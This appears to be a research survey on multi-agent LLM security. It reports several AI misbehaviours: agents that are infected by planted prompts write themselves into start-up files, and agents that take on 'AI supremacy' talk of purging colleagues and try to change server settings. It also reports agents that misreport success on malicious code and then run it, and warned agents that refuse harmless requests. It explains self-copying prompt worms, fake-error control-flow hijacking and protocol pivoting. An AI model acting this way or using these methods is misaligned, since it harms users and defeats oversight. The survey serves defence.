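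A purpose check limits what the receiver may do with a message. Jing and colleagues argue that a message from another agent should remain "a bounded contribution rather than an unverified control signal". The coordinator may, for instance, use the mail reader's messages as a description of an invoice, but not as approval for a payment or an instruction to send out the case file. Consistent with this idea, the attack on ChatDev failed through agents that had no part in writing code. But it often worked through agents whose job was to produce code, which shows the limits of a purpose check. A false account number would also pass, because reporting account numbers is part of the mail reader's job.

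For longer conversations, Unit 42 proposes a "task anchor". The client agent records the user's original request, compares each later message from the remote agent with it, and ends the session if the conversation moves too far away. This should catch a share purchase in the middle of a request for news. It is less likely to catch a question about the user's investments, because a research assistant could plausibly need that information to choose relevant news. Unit 42 does not report how well the method works.

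Checks on individual messages can also miss a problem that builds up over several steps. Yang and colleagues note that every exchange may be valid by itself while a summary along the way omits where a piece of information came from. In the invoice system, the account number starts as text in a stranger's attachment and ends up in a signed approval from the policy checker. If a record of its origin stayed with the number throughout, the company could block payments to any account whose only source is incoming mail.

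## Prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent

Planted text can instruct an agent both to do something the attacker wants and to copy the text to a place where another agent will read it. An attacker who can reach only the agent that reads mail can use such a self-copying prompt to try to reach the agent that makes payments.

In the invoice system, the cycle would begin when the mail reader opens an attachment containing such text (entry). If it follows the text instead of summarising the invoice (adoption), it repeats the text in its output (copying), which the coordinator receives as a report from another agent (transmission). The coordinator may then pass the text to the policy checker and the payment agent in the same way. When the job ends, the software clears each agent's context, the text currently given to its model. This ends the infection unless a copy remains in the case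 file or in an agent's memory (persistence). If the case file contains a copy, an agent that opens it a week later can start the cycle again.

### Three ways of copying

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these attacks by how the copying happens. In some systems, the architecture does the copying. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a memory stores incoming messages or images unchanged and a search function adds stored items to the model's input when they resemble the current task. The planted material stays intact because ordinary software stores and retrieves it.

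Other attacks force the model to repeat the text. Yu and colleagues (2025) used strings that make a model reproduce them as soon as they enter its context. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that these strings spread well but leave the agent unable to do anything else for the attacker. Contagious blocking deliberately aims for this effect, tying up every agent it reaches.

The third way is persuasion. The agent accepts the reasons given in the text and passes the idea on, often in its own words. It can still use its tools, but the message may change a little with every retelling.

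A defender needs to know which of these is happening. Ordinary software can catch an exact copy by comparing outgoing messages with incoming ones, but it will often miss a paraphrase. A warning in the agent's instructions might help it resist persuasion, but won't stop a database from storing whatever arrives.

### Morris II and Agent Smith

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris II, an early example named after the 1988 internet worm, to attack e-mail assistants that draft replies with the help of stored messages. The attacker sends one e-mail containing instructions to copy its text, and the assistant stores it. When the assistant later retrieves the e-mail to answer another message, the model follows the instructions and includes the planted text in the reply, possibly along with personal data from other e-mails. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle repeats. The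 researchers tested the attack on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, a model that also reads images. They later proposed a filter that caught every worm message in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones.

Morris II never takes control of the assistant itself. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the worm stops spreading from a mailbox once the assistant no longer retrieves the poisoned message.

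In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an image instead of text. They simulated up to one million agents running LLaVA-1.5, each with an album of images, and paired them at random. In each pair, one agent retrieved an image from its album and sent it with a question, and the other answered and added the image to its own album. The researchers altered one image so that agents would tend to retrieve it and then produce harmful output. The software made every copy, so the image stayed unchanged as it spread.

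### When an infection spreads and when it dies out

The pairing rule is simple enough to give an equation for the spread. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image. In each round, half the agents answer questions. A clean answerer meets a carrier with probability *c*, and the image then takes hold with probability *β*. New carriers therefore make up ½*βc*(1 − *c*) of all agents. Meanwhile, each carrier loses the image with probability *γ*, for instance because newer images push it out of a full album. The change in one round is

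Δ*c* = ½*βc*(1 − *c*) − *γc*

At the start, *c* is tiny and 1 − *c* is almost 1, so the change is about (*β*/2 − *γ*)*c*. The infection grows only if *β* is greater than 2*γ*. It stops growing when the gains equal the losses, at *c* = 1 − 2*γ*/*β*.

Suppose there are a million agents and one carrier, with *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.1. The number of carriers grows by about 30% per round at first. After 27 rounds there are about 1,200 on average, or roughly one agent in a thousand. The number eventually settles at 750,000. A population ten times larger would delay this by only about nine rounds. If agents lost the image with probability 0.4 or more, the infection would die out. These figures are averages, and in any one run the first carrier can lose the image before passing it on.

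The equation assumes that any agent can meet any other, so it poorly describes the invoice system, where everything goes through the coordinator. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Smith setting as abstract and unrealistic.

The threshold does show up in a more natural setting, however. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, simulated a small town in which GPT-4o agents chatted in random pairs and remembered their conversations. A self-copying prompt reached all 10 agents after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 agents of a larger town after about 11. But this worked only because the prompt also manipulated the model that rated the importance of each memory into scoring it 10 out of 10. When the prompt didn't do this, it scored 1.94, the agents stopped retrieving it, and the infection disappeared within a few turns. In the equation's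 terms, forgetting had raised *γ* above the threshold.

### Why a chain is harder

An attacker may want to reach one particular agent rather than as many as possible. If each hop succeeds independently with probability *p*, a chain of *k* hops succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.8, two hops succeed 64% of the time, five hops 33% and ten hops 11%. In the invoice system, the payment agent is two hops from the mail reader by message but only one through the case file, which both agents use. Shared state can therefore undo much of the protection of a long chain.

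Lee and Tiwari compared self-copying prompts with a simpler injection on chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The simpler injection contained an instruction for the first agent to tell the next one to perform an action, but no instruction to keep copying the prompt. They planted both kinds in e-mails, PDFs and web pages. Each agent saw the full message history in some trials and only part of it in others.

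When agents had the full history, the self-copying prompt was more successful than the simpler injection at scams, malware links and manipulated content. Its success rate was 13.9% higher with GPT-4o and 209% higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Data theft requires one agent to fetch records and another to send them out, and the simpler injection did better at this by an average of 8.5% when there were more than three agents. Lee and Tiwari suggest that also having to copy the prompt made a complicated task harder. With partial histories, the self-copying prompt's success rate fell by about 20% because it stopped spreading if a single agent failed to copy it, while the simpler injection rarely got past two agents.

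GPT-4o, the stronger model, was not clearly safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was better at recognising and ignoring planted text, but when it did follow the text, it copied the prompt and carried out the task more reliably. When attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, it was often because the model garbled the prompt or did nothing useful.

Lee and Tiwari also proposed LLM Tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiver can tell it from a user's request. Alone, it reduced attack success by only 5%. The best of the other defences marks text from other agents with a special symbol, but attacks adapted to it succeeded 76% of the time. Combining tagging with marking stopped every attack, and combining tagging with an instruction never to modify the user's request left a success rate of 3%. The attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically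 generated ones may get past such defences.

### Ideas that spread through a coding team

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied persuasion with newer models. In their first setting, six agents shared a queue of programming tasks and each ran for 30 turns. Five were ordinary coding agents. The sixth received a "seed", a system prompt (standing instructions given before any conversation) that gave it a belief and the urge to spread it. It could only send private messages, so it had to persuade the others.

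The researchers tested two harmless causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, and two harmful ones, AI supremacy over humans and the dominance of one country. Contagious seeds are difficult to write by hand, so the researchers had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite candidates in repeated rounds, typically nine. They scored each version by how well it spread and carried the best ones into the next round.

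A second model read each agent's memory file at the end and scored it from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. For whale welfare, an agent that just retold a story about a whale scored 1. To score 3, it had to promote the cause independently, for example by proposing protective measures or building a tool for whale research. This criterion for conversion is strict, but it can miss an agent that spreads a message without recording it in its memory file. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, appeared resistant to the AI welfare message because it did not write to that file.

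With that exception, the harmless causes spread across the tested models. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers bred the harmful seeds on Gemini 3 Flash. The evidence for Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance is stronger, because they first tried to breed the seeds on that model and always failed.

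Some infected teams abandoned their programming tasks. With the AI supremacy seed, agents running Gemini 3 Flash wrote manifestos, changed start-up files so that the message would survive, and discussed "purging" colleagues who had not converted. The most serious action was an attempt to alter the cloud server's settings, which happened in one of 20 trials.

Topology also mattered. When the first infected agent could message only one colleague, who could then message the rest, infection rates were low for every cause. Most of the spread in the fully connected team had come directly from the first infected agent, so the original experiment had required little copying.

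### A chain of agents with no memory of each other

The second setting in *Mind Viruses* tests copying directly. Two agents exchange messages for up to ten turns each, then lose their contexts and keep only their files. The newly infected agents then meet clean ones, and this repeats for five to ten hops, with a fixed number of meetings at each hop. Each agent has a file called SOUL.md, which describes its character and goals. The agent can edit this file, and the software loads it into the agent's system prompt at every start.

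Beliefs often changed as messages passed from agent to agent. A message about the rights of AI systems became a vague tradition of remembering other agents, and one about American dominance turned into advice about a type of computer. The altered messages still spread at much the same rate, so an attacker could end up with a contagious message that no longer served any purpose. The breeding process produced a remedy, which was to include instructions to copy at least part of the text word for word.

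Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested seeds that called for an action: creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool, deleting a user's files, or running an installation script from an unknown source. Seeds for all four actions spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One for stealing secrets had some success on Gemini 3 Flash but failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5. Whether an infected agent passed the text on depended heavily on where it had stored it:

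| Spreading agent | Next agent infected | Failed because of the spreader | Failed because of the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, text in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, text in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

When the text was in an ordinary file, agents often did not read it after a restart, or read it and ignored it. Persistence is therefore dangerous here because of write access to the standing instructions.

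If each hop succeeds with probability *p* = 55%, a particular chain of five hops would succeed only about 5% of the time. But an infected agent has a chance to start a new chain with each agent it meets. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the infection tends to grow if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which here is about two. The infection can therefore spread rapidly through a large population even if it is unlikely to reach a particular distant agent.

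The models resisted action seeds differently from beliefs. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the belief in AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action seeds as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the text in its SOUL.md, and warned the other agent instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less when its SOUL.md was empty. Agents with nothing to do were generally easier to infect, and those with programming tasks often worked on them and didn't pass the text on.

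The strongest protection was a short paragraph in SOUL.md warning that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. With this warning, the action seeds stopped spreading, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text. The researchers then bred more than 150 new seeds to get past the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond one hop, and only one could infect a first agent, in about 5% of attempts.

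### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for agents, with tens of thousands of them at its peak, so self-copying prompts could in principle spread there outside a laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined a collection of 1.4 million posts up to 18 March 2026. They removed a spam campaign for a crypto token, which made up half the posts, and searched the rest for phrases typical of self-copying prompts. A language model then checked the roughly 35,000 matches and classified about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, as attempts to spread such prompts.

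The researchers found no clear case of a prompt spreading from one agent to a second, and from the second to a third. In the most prominent attempt, a post asked readers to write in a particular forum and add the same invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the traffic. A few other agents complied, but the activity ended soon after the seven accounts stopped.

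An invented religion called Crustafarianism was a partial exception, remaining active a little longer after its main promoter slowed down. Its installation command replaced an agent's SOUL.md without any persuasion. But other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing that command, and some of the interest may have come from the agents' human owners.

The search relied on explicit phrases, so it could have missed subtler messages, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call it a light study. But an experiment on a small private copy of Moltbook had a similar result. Even seeds bred for that setting never reached a second agent through posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and when an infected agent wrote its own post, it mixed the instructions with so much other material that they lost their effect.

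### AgentWorm and the limits of a warning

Zhang and colleagues had more success infecting agents. They attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, on an isolated network. They tried to get the agent to write planted text into AGENTS.md, a file of operating rules that OpenClaw loads at every start. An infected agent could pass the text on as a link to a web page, a recommendation to install a malicious skill (an add-on package), or a direct message. They counted a trial as a success only if the text got into the file, the planted action ran after a restart, and the agent then passed the text on during a routine exchange.

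The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. It succeeded most often through skills, at 82%, compared with 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. Repeated attempts raised the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three.

In a separate test of chains of up to five hops, chains averaged 4.8 hops for skills, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. Links and skills point to a fixed copy, but a model has to rewrite each direct message, and the instructions became weaker and vaguer as they travelled. The reported success rate for direct messages was 74% per hop. At a constant 74%, chains would average only 2.2 hops, so the early hops probably succeeded more often than the later ones. *p*ᵏ is therefore only an approximation when the text weakens along the chain.

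Zhang and colleagues also projected the spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, using a model similar to the one for Agent Smith. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95 to 97% of all agents end up infected, depending on the model; if owners clean half, 37 to 58% do. These figures assume that each agent has five contacts per cycle, which the researchers did not measure. With one contact and half the infected agents cleaned, the infection dies out. Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread in practice, where people may intervene and other messages compete for the agents' attention. Given what happened on Moltbook, the projection is more useful as an illustration of the threshold than as a forecast.

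Written warnings worked much less well in their tests than in *Mind Viruses*, where protection was near-total. On four of the models, attacks succeeded 65% of the time without a warning, 55% with general advice to be careful, and 53% with a rule to treat outside content as data and never as instructions. Adding an explicit ban on changing the agent's own files on instructions from messages, web pages or skills lowered the rate only to 37%.

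Both results may be right. None of Zhang and colleagues' warnings described self-copying text, the one feature all the seeds in *Mind Viruses* shared. The models also differed. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred seeds against their warning only on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had already resisted the harmful beliefs without a warning. A company that runs another model cannot assume that the same warning will protect it.

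### The price of suspicion

A warning can also make agents refuse legitimate requests from one another. Peigné and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated research laboratory with seven agents, using five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They sent a malicious instruction to one agent and recorded whether the team eventually carried it out. In a separate test, they gave individual agents unusual but harmless requests.

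The study compared two kinds of defence. One was a safety instruction telling the agents to beware of suspicious messages. The other, called a "vaccine", was a false memory of receiving a malicious request, unrelated to the one in the test, and handling it safely. Each had a passive version, which focused on refusing, and an active version, in which the agent also worked to stop the spread.

| Defence | Runs in which the attack failed | Harmless requests accepted |
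|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the team safer but much less cooperative. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, acceptance of harmless but odd requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instruction and to 16.7% with the active one. The vaccines barely reduced cooperation. An example may have shown the agents what a malicious request looks like, while the general instruction may have made them wary of anything unusual. Although the defenses helped on average, the passive vaccine did nothing for GPT-4o mini, and both instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo easier to attack. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation.

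It is unclear whether the warning in *Mind Viruses* avoids this trade-off. It resembles the active instruction because it tells agents to refuse and to help stop the spread. But it describes one pattern instead of suspicious messages in general, so it may interfere less with ordinary cooperation. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report that effect, and agents have good reasons to ask each other to do something and pass it on. If the invoice company changes its approval form, the coordinator may tell the policy checker to use the new one and inform the other agents. A warned agent could mistake that for an infection. A fair test would give warned and unwarned agents the same legitimate requests of this kind and compare how many they carry out.

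Some controls don't depend on an agent's judgement. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw's sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a temporary environment and discards any file changes when the session ends. The planted text never reached the real AGENTS.md, and the attack's success rate fell to zero. Blocking the agent's system commands stopped the planted actions, but the agents still wrote the text into their files and passed it on almost as often as before.

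The sandbox also prevents an agent from improving its operating rules, since the agent cannot permanently change them. It may not stop an agent from passing the text on before the session ends, and it does not remove the text from agents that already carry it, so someone still has to clean their memory and files. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on.

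## How a compromised agent borrows the authority of others

A compromised agent has only its own tools, but it can do more damage if agents with better tools act on its reports. In the earlier example of an invoice with planted instructions, the mail reader's false report of an approval led to a transfer that it could not have made itself. The false claim passes three readers on the way:

| Form of the claim | What the reader takes it for | What the reader can do |
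|---|---|---|
| Text in an attachment | A stranger's document | The mail reader can send replies and write to the case file |
| The mail reader's report | A colleague's finding | The coordinator can give tasks to every agent |
| A payment order | An instruction from the orchestrator | The payment agent can transfer money |

A claim can pass unchanged from agent to agent while its apparent source becomes more trustworthy at each step and each recipient has more power than the last. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "trust propagation" for the way authority moves along a chain of delegation. The danger is that agents may accept each other's instructions and summaries without verifying the sender's authority.

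The payment agent is then a confused deputy, Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program that misuses its legitimate authority because a less privileged program led it to. The attacker doesn't need the bank credentials or a forged message.

### Listing the paths

A team can look for such chains before an attacker does, by listing every path from untrusted input to a privileged tool:

1. Mark every source that outsiders can write to, such as a mailbox or a web page.
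2. Mark every tool whose misuse would break one of the owner's rules.
3. Draw an arrow wherever one agent can send another a message. Add arrows to and from shared state for agents that write to it or read it.
4. Follow the arrows from each marked source to each marked tool and write down every path.
5. Next to each path, note any check that does not depend on a language model's judgement.

In the invoice system, the marked source is the mailbox, and the marked tools are the bank transfer and the mail reader's reply tool. The path to the reply tool involves only one agent, so any failure there is inherited. Six paths lead to the bank transfer, if none may visit the same place twice:

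- mail reader → coordinator → payment agent
- mail reader → coordinator → case file → payment agent
- mail reader → coordinator → policy checker → case file → payment agent
- mail reader → case file → payment agent
- mail reader → case file → coordinator → payment agent
- mail reader → case file → policy checker → coordinator → payment agent

The list omits the normal route of a legitimate invoice because that route passes through the coordinator twice. Only two of the six paths include the policy checker. On the other four, the main obstacle is the payment agent's rule that an order must include an approval, and a language model decides whether the text it receives contains one.

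If the payment agent couldn't read the case file, three of the six paths would disappear. The other three end with an order from the coordinator. The number of paths grows quickly as a company adds agents, but each path still ends at the tool, so a check directly in front of the tool also covers paths that nobody listed.

The list is only as accurate as the arrows. In many frameworks, the orchestrator chooses the next agent at runtime, so it has an arrow to every agent, including those the current task does not need.

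### Hijacking the control flow

An orchestrator decides the order in which agents act, called the system's control flow, partly from status reports and error messages. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows that an attacker can fake these. In the paper's simplest attack, a user asks to see what is in a file. The file-reading agent opens it and finds text that looks like an error message, saying the file can only be viewed by running it as a program. The agent reports this "error" to the orchestrator, which tries to solve the problem by asking the code-running agent to run the file. The attack exploits the system's ability to recover from errors, which it needs for ordinary work.

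The researchers tested three open-source frameworks: AutoGen with three kinds of orchestrator, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash, all models from 2024. In most trials, the malicious program would have given the attacker remote control of the user's computer. A modified code-running agent recorded the attempt instead of running the program.

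When the attack started from a malicious web page, it succeeded in 45 to 64% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. The paper reports these figures as averages across models, but averaging its results for individual models gives higher rates, about 49 to 77%. With AutoGen, the attack still succeeded in 27 to 36% of runs when it used a screenshot of the page, so a filter that only reads text would miss some attacks. A variant that collected personal data and sent it out succeeded in 3 to 65% of runs with CrewAI. Running the agents in an isolated container would not prevent this, because they need the data inside the container to do their work.

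GPT-4o never ran such a program when the user asked directly, but the web page attack on systems running GPT-4o succeeded in 58 to 90% of runs. Three older prompt injection templates worked at most 1% of the time. This is good evidence that a model's refusals do not protect the system it is part of. The results do not show how much of the effect comes from having several agents, because none of the baselines gave the same false error message to a single agent with all the tools.

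The logs include runs in which one agent refused or warned against malicious code, but other agents still went ahead with it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious script. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. Another system finished a harmless task, then looked through the rest of the folder without being asked and executed one of the attack files.

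A second model used to check whether each step fits the user's request may still approve a harmful one, because a false error message makes that step look like the way to fulfil the request. Safin and colleagues cite Ando's name for this problem, the "Alignment Paradox".

Fixing the order of the agents is not enough either. One of the AutoGen orchestrators gives agents turns in a set sequence, and the web page attack still succeeded in 60 to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The sequence included the code-running agent, so it always got a turn. A stricter rule would exclude that agent from any task that only requires reading. The attacker could then not borrow its authority during those tasks, but tasks that need code would remain exposed.

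### Whether models obey agents more readily than users

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to get agents to install malware through a direct request, a retrieved document, or a request from another agent. The often-cited success rates of 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4%, respectively, come from the paper's first version and are shares of the models tested, not of attempts.

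The current version tests 18 models with six malicious prompts per route, and a model counts as vulnerable if even one prompt works. The paper also gives the outcome for each combination of model and prompt, which makes it possible to count them:

| Source of the command | Vulnerable models, first version | Vulnerable models, current version | Successful combinations, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
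| Direct request | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Retrieved document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Another agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

The last column is closest to a success rate per attempt, but it doesn't show how often a given prompt would work if an attacker repeated it.

Testing more prompts changed the results considerably. In the first version, Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model to resist attacks through all three routes. In the current version, it ran the malware for one of the six direct prompts, one of the six in documents and four of the six that came through another agent. The original ranking of the routes no longer holds either, since retrieved documents are now the least effective.

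Across all models, commands from another agent succeeded only slightly more often than direct requests. The difference was much larger for the four models that were hardest to attack directly: Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. Together, they ran the malware in response to 6 of 24 direct prompts and 18 of 24 prompts from another agent. Selecting these models for their low direct scores exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the other fourteen models ran the malware slightly less often when the prompt came from another agent, 70 times out of 84 compared with 74. Borrowed authority seems to matter most when a model would otherwise refuse.

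Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply laxer safety rules to other agents than to people, but differences in how the command was presented could also explain the result. The direct prompts and the documents surrounded the command with pushy demands to run it at once. The second agent received only the command, and its own instructions told it to expect work from other agents. It may have complied because the warning signs were missing, regardless of who sent the command. Having a user send the same bare command would help separate the two explanations.

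The researchers also tested three models with a tool designed only to check whether a network address responds. Attacks through direct requests and documents still succeeded because the models passed the tool an extra command along with the address. The attack through a second agent failed on all three models because that agent extracted the address and ignored the rest, so the link between the agents protected the system. But the attack through the second agent worked on all three again when the tool was a file-search program that can also run other commands. A narrow tool limits what an attacker can borrow, provided that it cannot be used for anything else.

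### Protocol pivoting

Infobae reported in 2026 that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, had found similar weaknesses over five months in software at organisations including JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and French government bodies. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), also lists systems linked to Google and the US federal government.

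In what Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting, an attacker sends a malicious instruction through one communication protocol to exploit the trust built into another. The first agent passes the instruction on as an ordinary task, and a second agent carries it out, although it might have rejected the same request from an outsider. In some cases, the attacker can get a server to contact internal addresses that are unreachable from outside.

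The most serious flaw in the two reports, with a severity score of 8 out of 10, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. The software followed redirects to internal addresses without properly checking where they led. Google fixed the flaw by restricting the permitted addresses. A flaw in a Rapid7 tool scored only 2.7, and Rapid7 fixed it too.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. The attack does begin with prompt injection, but whether the later steps deserve their own name depends on whether the attack would fail without the second agent. Neither report describes testing this. The Google flaw doesn't seem specific to multi-agent systems, since a single agent with access to the same tool could presumably trigger it. The name is still useful if it reminds defenders to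 look beyond the agent that reads the planted text.

Google fixed the problem by making the software block all connections to forbidden addresses, regardless of who requested them or why, so the fix did not depend on a model recognising an attack.

### A check outside the model

Safin and colleagues tested the same principle on a system with four parts, built with the LangGraph framework. The Supervisor, which uses no language model, passes each task through the other three in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves documents, the Validator approves or rejects the task, and the Executor carries out approved actions on a test database of e-mail records. The Researcher and the Validator run on a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters.

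Before it acts, the Executor can require a signed token that is valid for one task and one use. It can also consult a policy oracle, which applies a set of rules to determine whether the requested action is allowed on the resources involved, without reading the retrieved documents.

In the first attack, memory poisoning, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that had the secret key for signing tokens and forged an approval for every task. In the second, agent hijacking, the Validator was genuine, but the Researcher agent retrieved a document that falsely claimed the task already had approval.

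The test used 60 tasks, of which 36 were safe and 24 unsafe. The researchers ran them with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition. They measured three things:

- The *Unsafe Action Rate* is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out.
- The *Judgment Bypass Rate* is *N_b*/*N_a*, where *N_a* is the number of attacked trials with an unsafe task and *N_b* is the number of these in which the attack bypassed the Validator's review. In the hijacking attack, this means that the Validator approved the unsafe task.
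- The *false positive rate* is the share of safe tasks that the system blocked.

| Attack | Protection | Unsafe actions | Judgement bypassed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | Token and policy oracle | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | Token and policy oracle | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
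| Agent hijacking | Token, policy oracle and Observer | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

The Judgment Bypass Rate counts failed reviews separately from harmful actions, which a single success rate would combine. With both checks on, memory poisoning still bypassed the review in every trial but never led to an unsafe action. However, the 100% bypass rate was guaranteed because the researchers had removed the real Validator. It doesn't measure how easily an attacker could compromise one.

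Safin and colleagues also tested the two checks separately, using one seed. The token alone was no better than no protection, because the attacker could sign a valid one, and "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The policy oracle alone gave the same result as both checks together. They did not test an attacker without the key, against whom the token should be more useful.

The oracle scored perfectly in the main experiment, but its rules mirrored the labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks, so it could hardly make a mistake. They repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and again saw no unsafe actions. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60. The experiment shows that the Executor obeys a correct policy even when the Validator has failed, but not how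 hard it is to write a correct policy for a real company.

In the hijacking attack, the Validator never approved an unsafe task, even without protection, so the authorization checks had nothing to block. However, it treated the false approval as suspicious and therefore rejected about half the safe tasks as well. The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% cannot be due to the token or the oracle, since these can only block actions that the Validator has approved. Safin and colleagues attribute it to variation in the Validator's judgement.

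The Observer, an extra call to the same model, removed false claims of approval before the Validator saw them. This reduced the number of blocked safe trials from 53 of 108 (49.1%) to 8 (7.4%). With the suspicious claim gone, the Validator could judge the tasks themselves, and it then approved about one in 24 unsafe tasks, which the policy oracle stopped.

In a separate test of 60 clean and 60 manipulated cases, the Observer classified every one correctly, but the test was easy because all the manipulated documents contained the same conspicuous kind of claim. Safin and colleagues warn readers not to expect similar results against an attacker who adapts, and they do not count the Observer as a security control.

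### What the check cannot see

An authorization check can block actions that an agent should never take, but it cannot detect when an agent takes a permitted action for a bad reason. The handwritten policy used only the action and the resources it would affect, and it classified all 60 tasks correctly, so every unsafe task must have been identifiable from those two facts.

The misdirected payment is a harder case, because the payment agent is meant to pay invoices. Even a policy that also checked the account against the company's records would allow payment to a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, unless it could check delivery records.

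A company could instead limit each request to what everyone behind it is allowed to do. Suppose *k* participants have contributed to a request, and *A₁*, *A₂* and so on are the sets of actions each may take or order. The request then carries only the actions that all of them share:

*A₁* ∩ *A₂* ∩ … ∩ *Aₖ*

The mail reader has no authority over payments, so no request that depends on its report could trigger a payment. This would prevent the attack, but it would also block every legitimate invoice, because they all arrive through the mail reader.

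The company can avoid this problem by taking the authority to pay from the purchase order, which an employee created, and treating the invoice only as a notice that payment is due. The order for invoice 118 might permit one payment of up to €4,200 to the supplier's verified account. The coordinator would pass this permission along with the task, and each agent could narrow it but not extend it. A compromised mail reader could still make the company pay a genuine supplier too early, but it could not choose the account or raise the limit. A token like the one in the LangGraph study could carry the permission, but the payment software should still look up the order, because an attacker with the signing key could write any permission into a token.

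A person could make the final decision, but only if the approval screen shows what will happen. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that a screen may describe one agent's general intention while hiding that a second agent will make a payment and a third will change financial records. They also predict that people will approve requests without reading them when several agents each ask for confirmation. Both points are arguments rather than measurements, and come from a threat list the group compiled with the help of generative AI. In the invoice system, the employee needs to see the amount, the account number and whether that number came from the company's records or from the invoice, because a button labelled "Pay invoice 118" shows none of these.

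## How malicious members sway group decisions

The invoice company could have five agents decide together whether an invoice is genuine, instead of relying on one policy checker. In voting, the agents' most common answer wins. In debate, as *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it, the agents answer alone, read one another's answers, revise their own over several rounds, and then vote. In judging, separate agents score the answers. In consensus, the agents exchange proposals until all of them, or a fixed share, agree on one.

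All four methods rely on some members catching the mistakes of others, so they work best when the members' errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

### What five votes are worth

Suppose each checker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three checkers are, which has the probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94.2%

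Voting has cut the error rate from 20% to about 6%.

Now suppose an attacker controls one checker and always makes it vote for the wrong answer. At least three of the four honest checkers must then be right:

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ ≈ 81.9%

The group is now hardly better than one honest checker working alone. With two hostile members, it is right only 51.2% of the time.

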